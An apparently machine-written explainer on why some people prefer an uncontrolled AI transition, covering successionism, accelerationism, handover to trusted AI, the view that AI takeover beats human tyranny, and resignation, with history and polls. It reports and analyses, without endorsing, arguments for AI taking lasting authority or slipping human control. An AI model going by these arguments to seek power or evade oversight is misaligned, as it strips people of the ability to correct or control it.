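# Why some people prefer an uncontrolled AI transition to a human-led future

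## What does it mean to prefer an AI takeoff to a human-led future?

Superintelligence is artificial intelligence far more capable than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task. Nobody has built it yet, but several companies say they aim to, and the people who expect them to succeed disagree about what should follow. Many want humans to decide how the technology arrives and to keep the final say afterwards. Others would accept, or even welcome, a world in which AI is in charge and no human institution can overrule it. Their reasons range from distrust of governments and companies to the belief that AI would do better than us.

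People in this debate use terms loosely. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025), a survey of expert statements, distinguishes artificial general intelligence (AGI), which can automate most of the tasks that humans perform, from superintelligence, which surpasses the brightest human minds in every domain. Some writers reserve "superintelligence" for AI that surpasses all of humanity combined.

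Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to superintelligence. A fast takeoff lasts days to months, and a slow one lasts years. People who expect a fast takeoff usually reason that AI can learn to do AI research. Once AI systems do most of that work, the pace no longer depends on how many skilled researchers a company can hire, and each generation of systems helps to build the next. Shortages of computing power and energy would still slow progress, though AI might ease them, for instance by designing better chips. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025), an introduction to AI risk from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, cites the board game Go as a precedent. Within a year, AI went from never winning a match against the weakest human professionals to never losing one against the strongest. The precedent is suggestive at best, because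 Go has fixed rules and an undisputed winner, which most of science and politics lack.

Alignment means making an AI system's aims match what its developers or humanity want. This is difficult because a capable system may pursue the letter of an aim by means nobody intended. *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026) gives the example of a system with the innocuous aim of keeping a person happy, which forcibly drugs that person because drugs are the surest way to do it. Developers and humanity may also want different things, so an AI that perfectly obeys its owner is aligned in one sense even if that owner is a dictator.

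A human-led future is one in which people, through governments, firms and other institutions, decide how AI is developed and keep the final say afterwards. This could mean a treaty that halts AI development, a national laboratory under parliamentary oversight, or a lightly regulated market. The people in charge need not be decent or elected. The most extreme case is human takeover, in which one person or a small group uses AI to seize lasting power over everyone else. People who think keeping humans in charge will probably lead to human takeover are comparing AI rule with a very different future from the one their opponents have in mind.

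The alternative to a human-led future is an uncontrolled transition, in which power shifts to AI and no human institution directs the shift or can reverse it. This could happen abruptly, through an AI takeover in which AI systems seize power against human wishes. It could also happen through gradual disempowerment, in which humans lose influence as AI replaces them in the economy, the state and culture.

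### How fast, and who decides

"Takeoff" refers to the speed of AI development, and "human-led" refers to who is in control. Contrasting them wrongly suggests that a person can't want both fast AI development and human control.

The investor Marc Andreessen, for example, wants both speed and human control. His "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" celebrates rapid technological progress, but in a passage Kulveit quotes in *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, he insists that humans will always be "the masters of technology, not mastered by technology". Some national security thinkers combine speed and control in a harsher way. Amadori and colleagues call this view the dominance doctrine. It holds that the first state or company to build superintelligence will gain overwhelming power over all rivals, and that its operators will be able to keep the system under their command. Anyone who believes this has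 a reason to race, but the goal is still power for humans.

Some people are open to giving AI control, but only under certain conditions. In *We Should Hand Off To Morally Reflective AIs* (2026), the blogger Bentham's Bulldog wants AIs to make most high-stakes decisions, but only "once they're aligned, coherent, and well-tested", which could take a long time. Kulveit considers the replacement of humanity by AI an evil, but allows that a future humanity might choose to hand over some control after becoming much wiser than it is now.

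So a person's view on how fast AI should be developed is poor evidence of their view on whether humans should stay in control. Someone can oppose AI regulation without wanting AI to govern, and someone who wants a ten-year delay may still want AI to govern afterward.

### Five positions

At least five positions get described as a preference for AI over human control. They differ in what their holders want, whether humans survive, and how much they rely on institutional pessimism, the belief that governments, companies and international bodies are too corrupt, incompetent or divided to handle AI well.

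Successionism is the view that AI replacing humanity would be acceptable or good. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, reports overhearing people in San Francisco say that it would be acceptable for all humans to disappear if something better took their place. They care about the worth of the successor, so someone who thought governments and companies worked well could still be a successionist. Some successionists do have a low opinion of humans. Kulveit quotes the writer Daniel Faggella calling a future of "dumb apes forever" a poor ending for life on Earth. That complaint is about the species, so reforming its governments would not answer it.

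Accelerationists hold that developers should build AI as fast as possible, with little or no regulation. Andreessen assumes that humans will be around to enjoy the results. But in the passage that Kulveit reproduces from the founding tenets of effective accelerationism, an online movement, the pseudonymous Beff Jezos argues that the universe favours arrangements of matter that capture more free energy, and that the movement should help this process along. Nothing in the passage requires those arrangements to include people. Accelerationists may distrust regulators, but they don't have to, since a strong enough faith in technology leads to the same view.

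Supporters of handover want humans to deliberately give lasting authority to an AI they judge trustworthy. They intend humanity to survive, and in Teslo's description it lives on, comfortably maintained, while AI sets the direction of its civilisation. How much people would give up depends on the version of handover. The draft *Types of Handoff to AIs* distinguishes handing off trust from handing off decision-making, either of which can happen without the other. If engineers approve every step an AI takes but could not detect sabotage, they have handed over trust while keeping the decisions. If an AI routes every delivery van in a country and a supervisor can switch it off at once, people have handed over the decisions but much less trust. Giving an AI lasting authority over humanity would involve both. Pessimism about institutions strengthens the case for handover but isn't necessary to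 it, because one can think human government tolerable and still expect a trustworthy superintelligence to govern better. In *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, published in December 2026, Williams (2026) challenged the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic over his rejection of the idea.

A fourth group would prefer AI takeover to human tyranny. They want humans to survive and do not want AI to seize power, but they fear what a human with a superintelligent servant might do even more than they fear the AI. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a research note and the best-known statement of this position, leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad, but still calls it a serious risk. Ranking the two takeovers this way requires only a dark view of the kind of person who would seize the world, and someone can hold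 that view while believing that existing institutions will stop such a person. Using the ranking as a reason to let AI slip human control also requires pessimism about institutions, because it assumes that courts, armies and voters would fail to prevent the tyranny.

The last position is resignation. Teslo opens with a developer at one of the large AI companies who expects a hopefully benevolent AI to rule over a permanently disempowered humanity. "It's not my preferred outcome," the developer says, but he adds that it would still be much better than everybody dying. He wants survival and has given up on the rest. He thinks that nobody can now stop superintelligence, and he sees no other future for humanity once it exists. The first belief is partly a judgement on institutions, since governments could in principle forbid the work. The second concerns the gap in ability between humans and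 superintelligence, and it would stand even if every government were honest and competent. Resignation can therefore draw on institutional pessimism, on fatalism (the belief that the outcome is fixed whatever anyone chooses), or, as often happens, on both.

### Preferring, predicting and tolerating

Preferring an outcome means choosing it over the available alternatives, which is different from thinking it likely or putting up with it while wishing for something else. People confuse the three in conversation, which makes the preference for AI control look more common than the evidence warrants.

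Predictions are the easiest statements to mistake for preferences. The three doctrines that Amadori and colleagues describe differ in what their adherents expect. Those who hold the extinction doctrine expect humanity to lose control of superintelligence, and most of the people associated with it are trying to prevent that. Bensinger and colleagues, for example, say that human extinction is the expected outcome if researchers build superintelligence with anything like today's methods, and they call for an aggressive policy response to avert it. A successionist could accept the same forecast and welcome it, so we can't infer how many people want AI to end up in charge from how many expect it to.

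Toleration is harder to classify, because it can have the same effects as preference. Teslo's developer wishes for a different future but works every day on the one he expects. Others, such as the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, oppose handover but have no plan for keeping humans in charge of a superintelligence. In *Being Against Handoverism*, Mowshowitz (2026) knows of only one alternative to handover that is not at least as doomed, which is not to build superintelligence. His objections to every plan for human control do not make him a supporter of AI rule.

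Preferences also come with conditions, and dropping the condition can reverse the meaning. Byrnes writes that in principle he would be happy for a ruthlessly goal-driven AI to be emperor of the universe if it created an awesome future for everyone. But he says trying to bring this about would be extremely dangerous, in part because someone would have to define "an awesome future for all" without leaving a loophole. Bentham's Bulldog also accepts AI authority under good conditions, but treats those conditions as a goal to work towards rather than a reason to stay away. An unconditional preference for AI to take charge, whatever its values turn out to be, is much rarer. Even the people Teslo overheard accepting human extinction attached a condition about what came next.

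### Extinction or a corrupt elite

A 2026 comment under Byrnes's post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the discussion of AI risk takes place, shows that ranking one outcome above another can be very different from recommending it. The commenter asked whom a superintelligence would be aligned to, and did not trust the heads of AI companies, the government or voters with it. A majority of voters, the commenter argued, might decide to "cure" whichever minority it disliked that year. The commenter thought that control would in practice fall to the sort of powerful people who had stayed friends with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein, and would rather be killed by an AI that cared nothing for humans than have a superintelligence obey such people.

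On its own, this reads as a very strong preference for AI takeover, and it clearly comes from pessimism about institutions of every kind. But the commenter concluded that nobody should build superintelligence at all, and that if people insisted on building it, delay was the next best thing. They compared the prospect to a terminal cancer diagnosis, where even a few years of remission would be immensely valuable.

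These views are consistent because the commenter was ranking three outcomes: no superintelligence at the top, extinction by AI well below it, and an all-powerful corrupt elite at the bottom. The remark that sounds like enthusiasm for AI compares only the lower two. That comparison was also hypothetical for the commenter, who believed that aligning a superintelligence is impossible and so no elite will ever have an obedient one. The commenter had strong reason to want development stopped, since they put the chance of avoiding doom at about one in six if somebody did build superintelligence. Nearly all of that chance was for a future in which AI keeps humans as house pets.

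Readers easily lose such distinctions. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* noticed that people were treating the "might" in the title as a "will". Going from "AI takeover is less bad than tyranny" to "let AI take over" is a much bigger step, and simple arithmetic shows what it requires.

Suppose someone values a decently governed human future at 100, an AI takeover at 10 and a human tyranny at 0. These numbers are invented, but they match the lesser-evil ranking. Now suppose that rushing AI development, or loosening human control over it, makes an AI takeover ten percentage points more likely. If all ten points come from tyranny, the expected value of the future rises by 1. If five come from tyranny and five from decent government, it falls by 4. With these values, the expected value rises only if more than nine tenths of the added probability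 comes from tyranny. So ranking AI takeover above tyranny gives someone a reason to want an uncontrolled takeoff only if they also believe that decent human government was very unlikely anyway.

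## Who has held this preference, and since when?

People predicted that machines would take over before anyone welcomed the idea. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler wrote to a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, that machines were evolving faster than animals and would one day rule the earth. He advised, perhaps not entirely seriously, destroying them all immediately. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec published a book that made a similar forecast and welcomed the outcome.

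In *Mind Children*, Moravec, who worked at Carnegie Mellon University, argued that human culture already passes from one generation to the next without genes, and that intelligent machines would in time carry it on without human bodies. The machines would work for their makers for a while and then become independent, and humans would fade out like elderly parents.

He did ask whether people could refuse. He thought a single country that stopped developing technology would be conquered by the Soviet Union or lose out to its trading partners, and he considered a worldwide pact unlikely. Better governments would not have changed his mind, because he also argued that even if a pact succeeded, a plague, an asteroid or the ageing sun would eventually kill a species that had stopped advancing.

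Similar ideas circulated among the extropians, a futurist group in the San Francisco Bay Area in the 1980s and 1990s. *The Silicon Man*, Ginevra Davis's March 2026 essay in Arena Magazine, describes them. They looked forward to the Singularity, the point at which self-improving AI moves beyond human understanding, and thought they had a moral duty to bring it about quickly because there was so much suffering on Earth. Many were libertarians who wanted little from governments. But the extropians expected to be present for the future themselves, either in better bodies or without bodies.

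One young enthusiast of the period was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became the best-known advocate of the view that superintelligence would kill everyone. In 1996, at the age of 17, he wrote in *Staring into the Singularity* that building superintelligence was the "Interim Meaning of Life", because such a mind would be likelier than any human to discover what is truly right. Bad government was only one of his many complaints, and he declared that he had had enough of dictatorships, torture chambers, disease, old age and world hunger. Within a decade he had lost his enthusiasm, along with the assumption that a sufficiently intelligent mind would care about what is right.

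Nick Land, who taught philosophy at the University of Warwick in the 1990s, described capitalism as a process by which artificial intelligence was assembling itself out of human materials. In *Meltdown* (1994) he wrote, apparently with relish, that "nothing human makes it out of the near-future." He wanted the systems that keep humans in charge, which he called the Human Security System, to fail.

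Land is the most openly hostile to human institutions of anyone in this history. In *The Dark Enlightenment* (2012) he attacked democracy, arguing that politicians buy votes with wealth that belongs to the future. He objected to governments because they held back capital and technology, and he never promised that people would be better off once the restraints were gone. This sets him apart from those who turn to AI because governments have let people down.

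In *The Artilect War* (2005), Hugo de Garis, an Australian-born researcher who tried to build artificial brains out of specialised electronics, called those who want to build godlike machines Cosmists and those who want to prevent it Terrans. He expected the dispute to end in a war that would kill billions of people later this century. He presented the book as a warning but admitted that he was a Cosmist at heart, because he could not bear the thought of humanity turning down the chance to create something so magnificent. Although such a war would be a failure of politics, that was not why he wanted the machines, and he had enough faith in government to argue for a world state in a later book.

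### The Page and Musk quarrel

The most famous argument over these ideas was between Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and Elon Musk, at a birthday party. The two were close friends in the early 2010s and disagreed about AI more than once. Musk worried that AI would escape human control, and Page called him a "speciesist", someone who favours his own species in the way a racist favours his own race. According to the physicist Max Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* (2017), Page argued passionately that "digital life is the natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution and that restraining it would be wrong.

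Secondary reports give different dates for the argument. Slashdot's *AI's 'Cheerful Apocalyptics'*, a digest of an essay by David A. Price, refers to "a 2017 conversation", but 2017 is the year Tegmark's book came out. Landymore's *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, which summarises the same essay, places the argument at Musk's birthday party in 2015. A 2023 *New York Times* investigation also gives 2015, while Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk, published the same year, places it at Musk's 2013 birthday party. The two men may well have argued at both parties.

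The 2017 date cannot be right if Musk's account is true. In December 2026, *Tablet* magazine released an interview with him, which Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026) condenses in Chinese. In it, Musk says his break with Page led to the founding of OpenAI. OpenAI was founded in December 2015, so the break would have come before then.

According to Tegmark, distrust of institutions influenced Page a little, since he feared that alarm about AI would delay the digital future or prompt the military to take over the technology. The rest of what we know about Page's view concerns the value of digital minds and comes from other people, chiefly Musk, who has competed with Google ever since. Musk also distrusted an institution, Google, so he founded OpenAI, which he intended to be a non-profit counterweight that would care about humanity's future.

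Later writers have used the quarrel to introduce the subject. The blogger Scott Alexander opens *Should The Future Be Human?* with it, then asks what AIs would need to be like for him to accept them as successors. He would be more willing, for instance, if they were clearly distinct individuals.

### Sutton's talks and Levandowski's church

In January 2015 Tegmark's organisation, the Future of Life Institute, brought AI researchers together in Puerto Rico to discuss the technology's risks. One speaker was Richard Sutton of the University of Alberta, who later shared the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, for his work on how machines learn by trial and error. According to notes of his talk, Sutton said that future AIs would not be under human control, and that enslaving superintelligent machines would turn them into adversaries. He also said that people needed to set up social, legal,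 political and cultural mechanisms so that things would go well, which suggests he did not think institutions were hopeless.

By 2023 his emphasis had changed. In *AI Succession*, a conference talk in Shanghai, Sutton described the transfer of power to AI as inevitable and urged his audience to embrace it and prepare. His slides quoted Moravec's advice that humans should give their machine descendants every advantage and then bow out. Sutton has since become more explicit about his suspicion of central control, whether over AIs or over people. This objection is political, and he combines it with considerable trust in voluntary cooperation. But he accepts succession mainly because he sees nothing sacred about the human species.

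In 2015 Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who helped start Google's self-driving car project, registered a religious organisation in California called Way of the Future. It was devoted to the worship of "a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". The magazine *Wired* first reported its existence in 2017, while Levandowski was at the centre of a trade secrets lawsuit between Google's car company and Uber.

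Levandowski reasoned that humans run the planet because they are cleverer than other animals, so something cleverer than humans will run it next, and people should make the handover peaceful. The church's website added that it might be important for machines to see who had been friendly to their cause. This view combines admiration with a fair amount of prudence, and it depends much more on fatalism than on any complaint about governments. Levandowski closed the church at the end of 2020, gave its funds of about $175,000 to the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil rights organisation, and announced a revival three years later.

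### From a private opinion to a movement

Until about 2022, people who welcomed AI succession were mostly individuals with a book or a talk. They were then joined by effective accelerationism, a movement founded by the physicist Guillaume Verdon, who wrote as Beff Jezos. Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026), by the reporter Sigal Samuel, quotes him calling the movement a "meta-religion" with "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that he doesn't care whether minds run on flesh or silicon. Many people who put "e/acc" in their social media profiles probably meant only that they disliked regulation, but the label didn't distinguish them from people who welcomed succession.

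Observers began to treat the mood as a cultural trend. A review in The New York Review of Books discusses the critic Adam Kirsch's argument that two seemingly opposed groups belong to one "revolt against humanity". The groups are environmentalists who despair of what people have done to the planet and technologists who hope that people will merge with machines. Kirsch thinks both groups expect human dominance to end soon and welcome its end. These environmentalists would object to humans running the Earth under any form of government.

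Daniel Faggella, who runs an AI market research business, hosts "Worthy Successor" symposia where successionists meet to discuss what an AI would have to be like to deserve to inherit the future. For him, it would have to be able to carry consciousness and value further than humans can. He held one symposium in June 2025 at a San Francisco mansion, where Davis was among the speakers, and another that September at the New York Academy of Sciences.

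Samuel attended the New York symposium on the condition that she name only the keynote speakers. Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, told the audience that AI could remain a tool for human flourishing. Faggella called him brave and said he was in "probably the only room in the country where most people disagree with you". Faggella then argued that it would be silly to tie every moral aspiration to the human species forever. The audience applauded loudly.

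Afterwards a couple of dozen people went for drinks on a hotel balcony, where they turned out to disagree about what they wanted. A biologist hoped that humans would merge with AI, and proposed letting AI work out how and then taking the AI "off the leash". He accepted that only a select group would make the transition. A researcher from a major AI company said it was fine if nobody survived, because AIs had learned from human writing and something of the human spirit would live on in them.

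In Vox's account, neither man mentioned corrupt governments or incompetent regulators. Faggella's argument doesn't start from them either. He has called for international coordination to stop companies and countries from racing to build whatever successor comes first, so his programme needs institutions that work unusually well.

In an October 2025 *Wall Street Journal* essay, Price nicknamed these people the "Cheerful Apocalyptics". He was used to dividing AI leaders into optimists, who thought alignment would be manageable, and doomers, who wanted to stop before AI killed everyone. This third group agreed that AI might displace humanity but wondered why anyone minded. Price saw two value judgements behind their view, a distaste for the human body and a belief that the stronger party deserves to win. Both are his interpretation, and a successionist would dispute the second, but he evidently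 did not think distrust of institutions united the group.

His most useful source on how many people hold this preference is Jaron Lanier, a virtual reality pioneer who works at Microsoft. In the extracts that Slashdot reproduces, Lanier says that AI researchers routinely express such views at dinners and parties. He says some complain that having children makes people too attached to the human species. He thinks that few people believe AI should replace humanity, but that those who do hold influential positions. Lanier has heard many of these conversations, but he is a long-standing critic of the industry, and dinner-table talk can't establish how common the view is.

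Davis's *The Silicon Man* is a long, sympathetic statement of the view. Its central proposal is that humanity's purpose may be to serve as a bootloader for superintelligence. A bootloader is a small program that runs when a computer starts, loads the main system and then falls idle. Carbon chemistry can produce life unaided, but silicon chips cannot assemble themselves, so in this account a creature able to mine silicon had to evolve first. Davis admits that the whole argument depends on whether the resulting minds will be good, and calls building them an act of trust.

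Davis's essay is somewhat pessimistic. Davis thinks even a perfect plan probably could not guarantee a good outcome for humans, because a superintelligence would act in ways nobody could foresee or counter. Honest regulators would have the same problem. But the essay mostly expresses gratitude for human civilisation, which Davis would like superintelligence to continue.

### Musk and the "biological bootloader"

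Davis borrowed the boot loader image from Musk, whose tone changed as he kept using it. In 2012 Musk told Demis Hassabis, the head of the AI company DeepMind, that a colony on Mars would protect humanity from a catastrophe on Earth. Hassabis replied that a hostile superintelligence could follow people there. Two years later Musk wrote that he hoped humans were "not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", but that it looked increasingly probable that they were. In April 2025 he repeated the forecast without saying he hoped it was wrong.

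In October 2026, Elon Musk caused an uproar by writing on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be "a great success condition for a biological bootloader". He was replying to a user who had pointed out that he had been using the word "superintelligence" since 2014. President Trump had signed an executive order in late September renaming artificial intelligence "Super Intelligence". Pearl (2026) reports in *Elon Musk Fully Surrenders to Trump on 'Super Intelligence'* that Musk adopted the term on 4 October and agreed to rename one of his companies to match.

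Several people took this as an endorsement of human replacement. *Would the Singularity Foment War?* (Torres, 2026) collects their reactions. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus called it terrifying and said that the richest man in the world was ready to replace humans with machines. The psychologist Geoffrey Miller thought Musk had finally revealed his real aim. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI, connected the post to other things Musk had said that week. By Ball's account, Musk had described AI as a successor species and suggested that AI models might have interests that count morally.

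IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Says Humanity Serving as Biological Bootloader for Machine Intelligence* (2026) interpreted the post more mildly, as a new version of Musk's old warning, and presented him as still considering AI dangerous.

The critics are right that something had changed, because "success" is a judgement of value and Musk had treated the same prospect as bad news in 2014. But the post doesn't mention humans dying out. A bootloader goes idle without being deleted, so the comparison, taken literally, implies that humans lose their importance but leaves open whether they survive. The post is also a single sentence from a conversation about a brand name, so it is weak evidence of anyone's final aims.

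Huxiu's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), an October article separate from the one on Musk's *Tablet* interview, summarizes his podcast interview with Isaacson, which came out on 20 October. Musk still saw AI as a threat to human survival. He thought it unrealistic, from an engineering standpoint, for humans to keep control of machines vastly smarter than themselves, and he expected AI to treat people roughly as people treat chimpanzees in a nature reserve. He believed no individual could stop the worldwide AI race, so he had decided to take part and try to steer it. In the December interview he said that humans might be a bootloader but that he was still on "team human", and he hoped that superintelligence would watch over humanity.

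Together, these statements fit resignation better than successionism. Musk predicts that humans will lose control, wants them to survive, and has found a way to feel good about the outcome. He is also pessimistic about government. He told Isaacson that cutting federal spending was politically impossible, because a powerful interest group stood behind every wasteful programme, and that only automation could rescue the public finances. This pessimism gives him a reason to want what AI can produce, but he doesn't use it to argue for letting AI rule.

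### What they build and whom they reach

The people in this recent history know one another through AI companies, conferences, social media and invitation-only events, and many of them would reject the successionist label. The philosopher Émile Torres, a fierce critic of the scene, thinks the label hides a larger group. In *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* (2026), Torres separates people who want independent AIs to displace humans from people who want to become digital beings themselves. Some in the second group strongly object to the first. Torres counts both as favouring human extinction, predicting that upgraded beings would have no use for ordinary people and would not keep them around for long. Many people in these groups, however, say they want to coexist.

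Some members of this milieu have financial backing. Verdon runs a company that aims to build the world's most energy-efficient computers, and its investors include Garry Tan, who heads the start-up funder Y Combinator, and Balaji Srinivasan, an entrepreneur who promotes "network states", new jurisdictions founded by online communities. Andreessen's manifesto lists Verdon's pseudonym and Nick Land among its "patron saints". These ties show sympathy with accelerationism but don't show that the investors want humanity replaced, and Andreessen insists that humans will remain the masters of technology.

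Samuel finds distrust of institutions more readily among these backers than among the guests on the balcony. She reports that several want to escape the control of democratic governments by founding colonies in space or self-governing cities on Earth. But they propose to replace the democratic state with another human institution, run by founders and investors, so they are still confident in at least one sort of human leadership.

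No government has adopted the replacement of humanity as an aim. But staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI attended the New York symposium, as did people from think tanks that Vox describes as directly shaping the American government's AI policy. Their attendance shows only interest, since Carson also attended, and he came to disagree. Wealthy accelerationists have much more direct access to the Trump administration, but they have asked it for freedom to build. An official who has never heard of the idea of a worthy successor may still make humanity's replacement more likely by blocking a safety law to please investors.

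## How common is the preference, and does distrust of institutions predict it?

Estimates of how common the preference is among people who build AI or work on its safety come largely from conversation and hearsay. Pollsters have surveyed the public much more carefully, but they usually ask about AI's dangers or the speed of its development, and only occasionally about who should be in charge.

### Estimates from inside the AI world

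According to Williams, Teslo estimated in November 2026 that 30–40% of the AI safety community (the researchers, funders and campaigners who try to prevent AI catastrophes) supports handover. Teslo thought the share was higher inside the AI companies.

Teslo published the essay three weeks after moving to San Francisco. It draws on what people told her, what she overheard, and published work such as Scott Alexander's defence of handover. These sources are good evidence that well-regarded people hold the view, but a poor basis for estimating what share of the community does. Even if she had picked 30 members at random and 35% of them had supported handover, the usual margin of error would be about 17 percentage points, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 18% to 52%. A newcomer's contacts are less reliable than a random sample, because people with striking opinions are more likely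 to voice them and to be remembered.

The figure also depends on what counts as support. Including people who are merely resigned to AI rule, like the developer quoted at the start of Teslo's essay, would raise it considerably. Her estimate doesn't cover successionism, which she thinks is uncommon, and she says most of the people she has in mind want humanity to survive.

In *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, Williams (2026) argues that effective altruism has become too open to handing the future to AI. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good, and it includes many AI safety researchers. In his December post, Williams calls handoverism (support for handing the future to AI) mainstream among effective altruists, but says other influential groups in AI are friendly to it too.

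"Mainstream" could mean that most members of the movement hold a view, or only that they can hold it without embarrassment. Williams wants "humanists" rather than the movement to lead on AI, so calling the view mainstream helps his case. He also cites Teslo's estimate, so his claim is not fully independent of it.

Mowshowitz quotes a November 2026 report by the news site Axios, whose unnamed sources described a version of handover as "a common view inside Anthropic". In this version, humanity would surrender some decision-making power to superintelligent AI. Mowshowitz thinks the wording is uncharitable, because anyone who lets an AI write software has already surrendered some decisions. The report was about executives at rival companies who criticised the view and had a commercial reason to attribute it to Anthropic.

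Some prominent researchers have rejected handover under their own names. Jan Leike, who works on alignment, disputed Dean Ball's claim that there was a "silent consensus" for it, and the computer scientist Boaz Barak says humans should keep control. But a few public denials can't show how common the view is either, especially if people hesitate to admit an unpopular opinion.

### What AI researchers and employees have told surveys

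Surveys of AI researchers have much larger samples, but they tend to ask for predictions rather than preferences. In October 2023, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published in leading AI journals and conferences (*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*). Asked about machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, 68% of respondents thought good outcomes were more likely than bad ones. Between 38% and 51%, depending on the wording of the question, gave at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would lead to something as bad as human extinction.

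A successionist and a committed opponent of AI could have given the same answers to these questions. The survey is also dated, since respondents collectively gave such machines only a 50% chance of arriving by 2047. But more than half thought that AI's potential to strengthen authoritarian control deserved substantial or extreme concern. This fear of powerful people with AI, already widespread among researchers, is behind the argument that AI takeover would be better than human tyranny.

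By late 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in one survey favoured slowing or stopping development of the most advanced systems (Sandle, 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*). In *Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), 1,171 employees of the leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to deliberately slow automated AI research. They warned that AI might soon improve faster than people could understand or control it. The signatories included OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jared Kaplan.

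The letter is strong evidence against the idea that everyone who builds AI wants an uncontrolled takeoff. The signatories explained that competition prevents any company or country from slowing down alone, and they asked a government for help, so they evidently thought institutions could be useful even though the necessary tools did not yet exist. But the letter does not rule out support for handover, because someone who hopes to give a trustworthy AI lasting authority has good reason to want more time to check whether it deserves it. The signatories were also self-selected, so we can't infer from their number what share of employees agreed.

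Public arguments about AI risk are seldom about whether humans ought to be replaced. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to break down the reasoning of guests on the Lex Fridman podcast. They collected 209 conclusions about existential risk and compared optimistic arguments with pessimistic ones. The two sides differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about cause and effect. For example, the AI researcher Yann LeCun, an optimist, and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, a pessimist, both treated human extinction as unacceptable, but they disagreed about matters such as how quickly AI would become dangerous and whether people could recover from mistakes.

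This suggests that many optimists welcome rapid AI development because they expect it to benefit humans. But podcast guests are not a random sample of AI researchers. Speakers also left about two fifths of their value judgements unstated, so a guest who was content for AI to replace humanity might not have said so.

### What the American public wants

About eight in ten American adults think it is "extremely" or "very" important for their government to ensure that AI stays under human control, according to a September poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (AP-NORC, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*, 2026). In the poll, 64% of respondents said AI was developing too fast, 27% about right and 8% too slow (Fortune, *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast*, 2026).

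Other pollsters have found similar results. In February, Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) reported that 63% thought AI was moving too quickly, 19% thought the pace was about right, 2% thought it was too slow and 16% were unsure. *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast* (Hendrix, 2026) compared five national polls from 2026 and found that between 55% and 77% said AI was moving too fast or should slow down. In November, Our World in Data, a research website, compared five surveys and found that more Americans were negative than positive about AI in every one.

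Accelerationism is therefore a small minority position. It is probably held by fewer people than the 2% to 8% who find progress too slow, since some of that group may only want better medicines sooner. Support for AI rule is a different position, since people can support it and still want a long delay.

The polling firm Blue Rose Research came much closer to asking about handover. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports the firm's results from a representative sample of just over 2,000 American adults. Sixty-eight per cent wanted humans to make all major decisions, 67% viewed an AI-run future negatively, and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. The poll described futures that AI companies present as successes, so respondents were objecting to more than extinction.

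The last figure doesn't show that the remaining 41% would accept a superintelligent ruler, since some of them may have been unsure. When the same poll asked about a world without work, 65% were opposed, 15% were unsure and 20% were in favour. If many respondents were also unsure about superintelligent rule, support for it was well under 41%.

Support for stopping AI appears to depend on how the question is worded. In the Blue Rose poll, 58% said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (September 2026) gave people four options for what American AI companies should do. Only 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, while 47% chose to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, from the same month, also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development without stopping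 it. People who would push the button when the alternative is doing nothing may prefer a slowdown when a poll offers one. Support for AI rule could also change with the options offered, so a single question can't show how firmly people hold that view.

Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a July 2026 survey of 5,154 adults about AI's role in decisions such as who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. Fewer than one in ten would give an unsupervised AI the last word on any of these decisions, and roughly half (45% to 54%, depending on the decision) wanted AI to play no part. The researchers recruited people online without drawing a random sample, then weighted the answers to match the population, so the exact percentages are less reliable than the overall pattern.

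These respondents also had experience with the technology, since 72% had used at least one major AI tool and 27% used AI every day. They were noticeably more willing to let AI assist with a decision than make it. If a human made the final decision, 34% would accept AI's help with hiring and 26% would accept it with parole. Most people who reject an AI parole officer would presumably want an AI government even less, though someone who thinks current systems are too unreliable might accept better ones.

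### Does distrust push people towards AI?

Distrust of human institutions is common in the United States, so if it were enough to make people want AI in charge, many Americans would want that. Quinnipiac found that 74% of adults had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, including 45% who had none. CBS News found that most Americans doubted the government would ensure that people use AI appropriately. In the AP-NORC poll, few people thought either major party had an advantage in handling AI, and 67% disapproved of how President Trump was dealing with it.

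Many Americans also fear people using AI more than AI itself. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 52% were more concerned about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI systems doing so. This is close to a premise of the argument that human takeover would be worse than AI takeover. But respondents may have been thinking of fraud or bioweapons, and they were asked only which danger worried them more. Someone could worry more about human misuse because it seems more likely, and still prefer a human takeover to an AI takeover.

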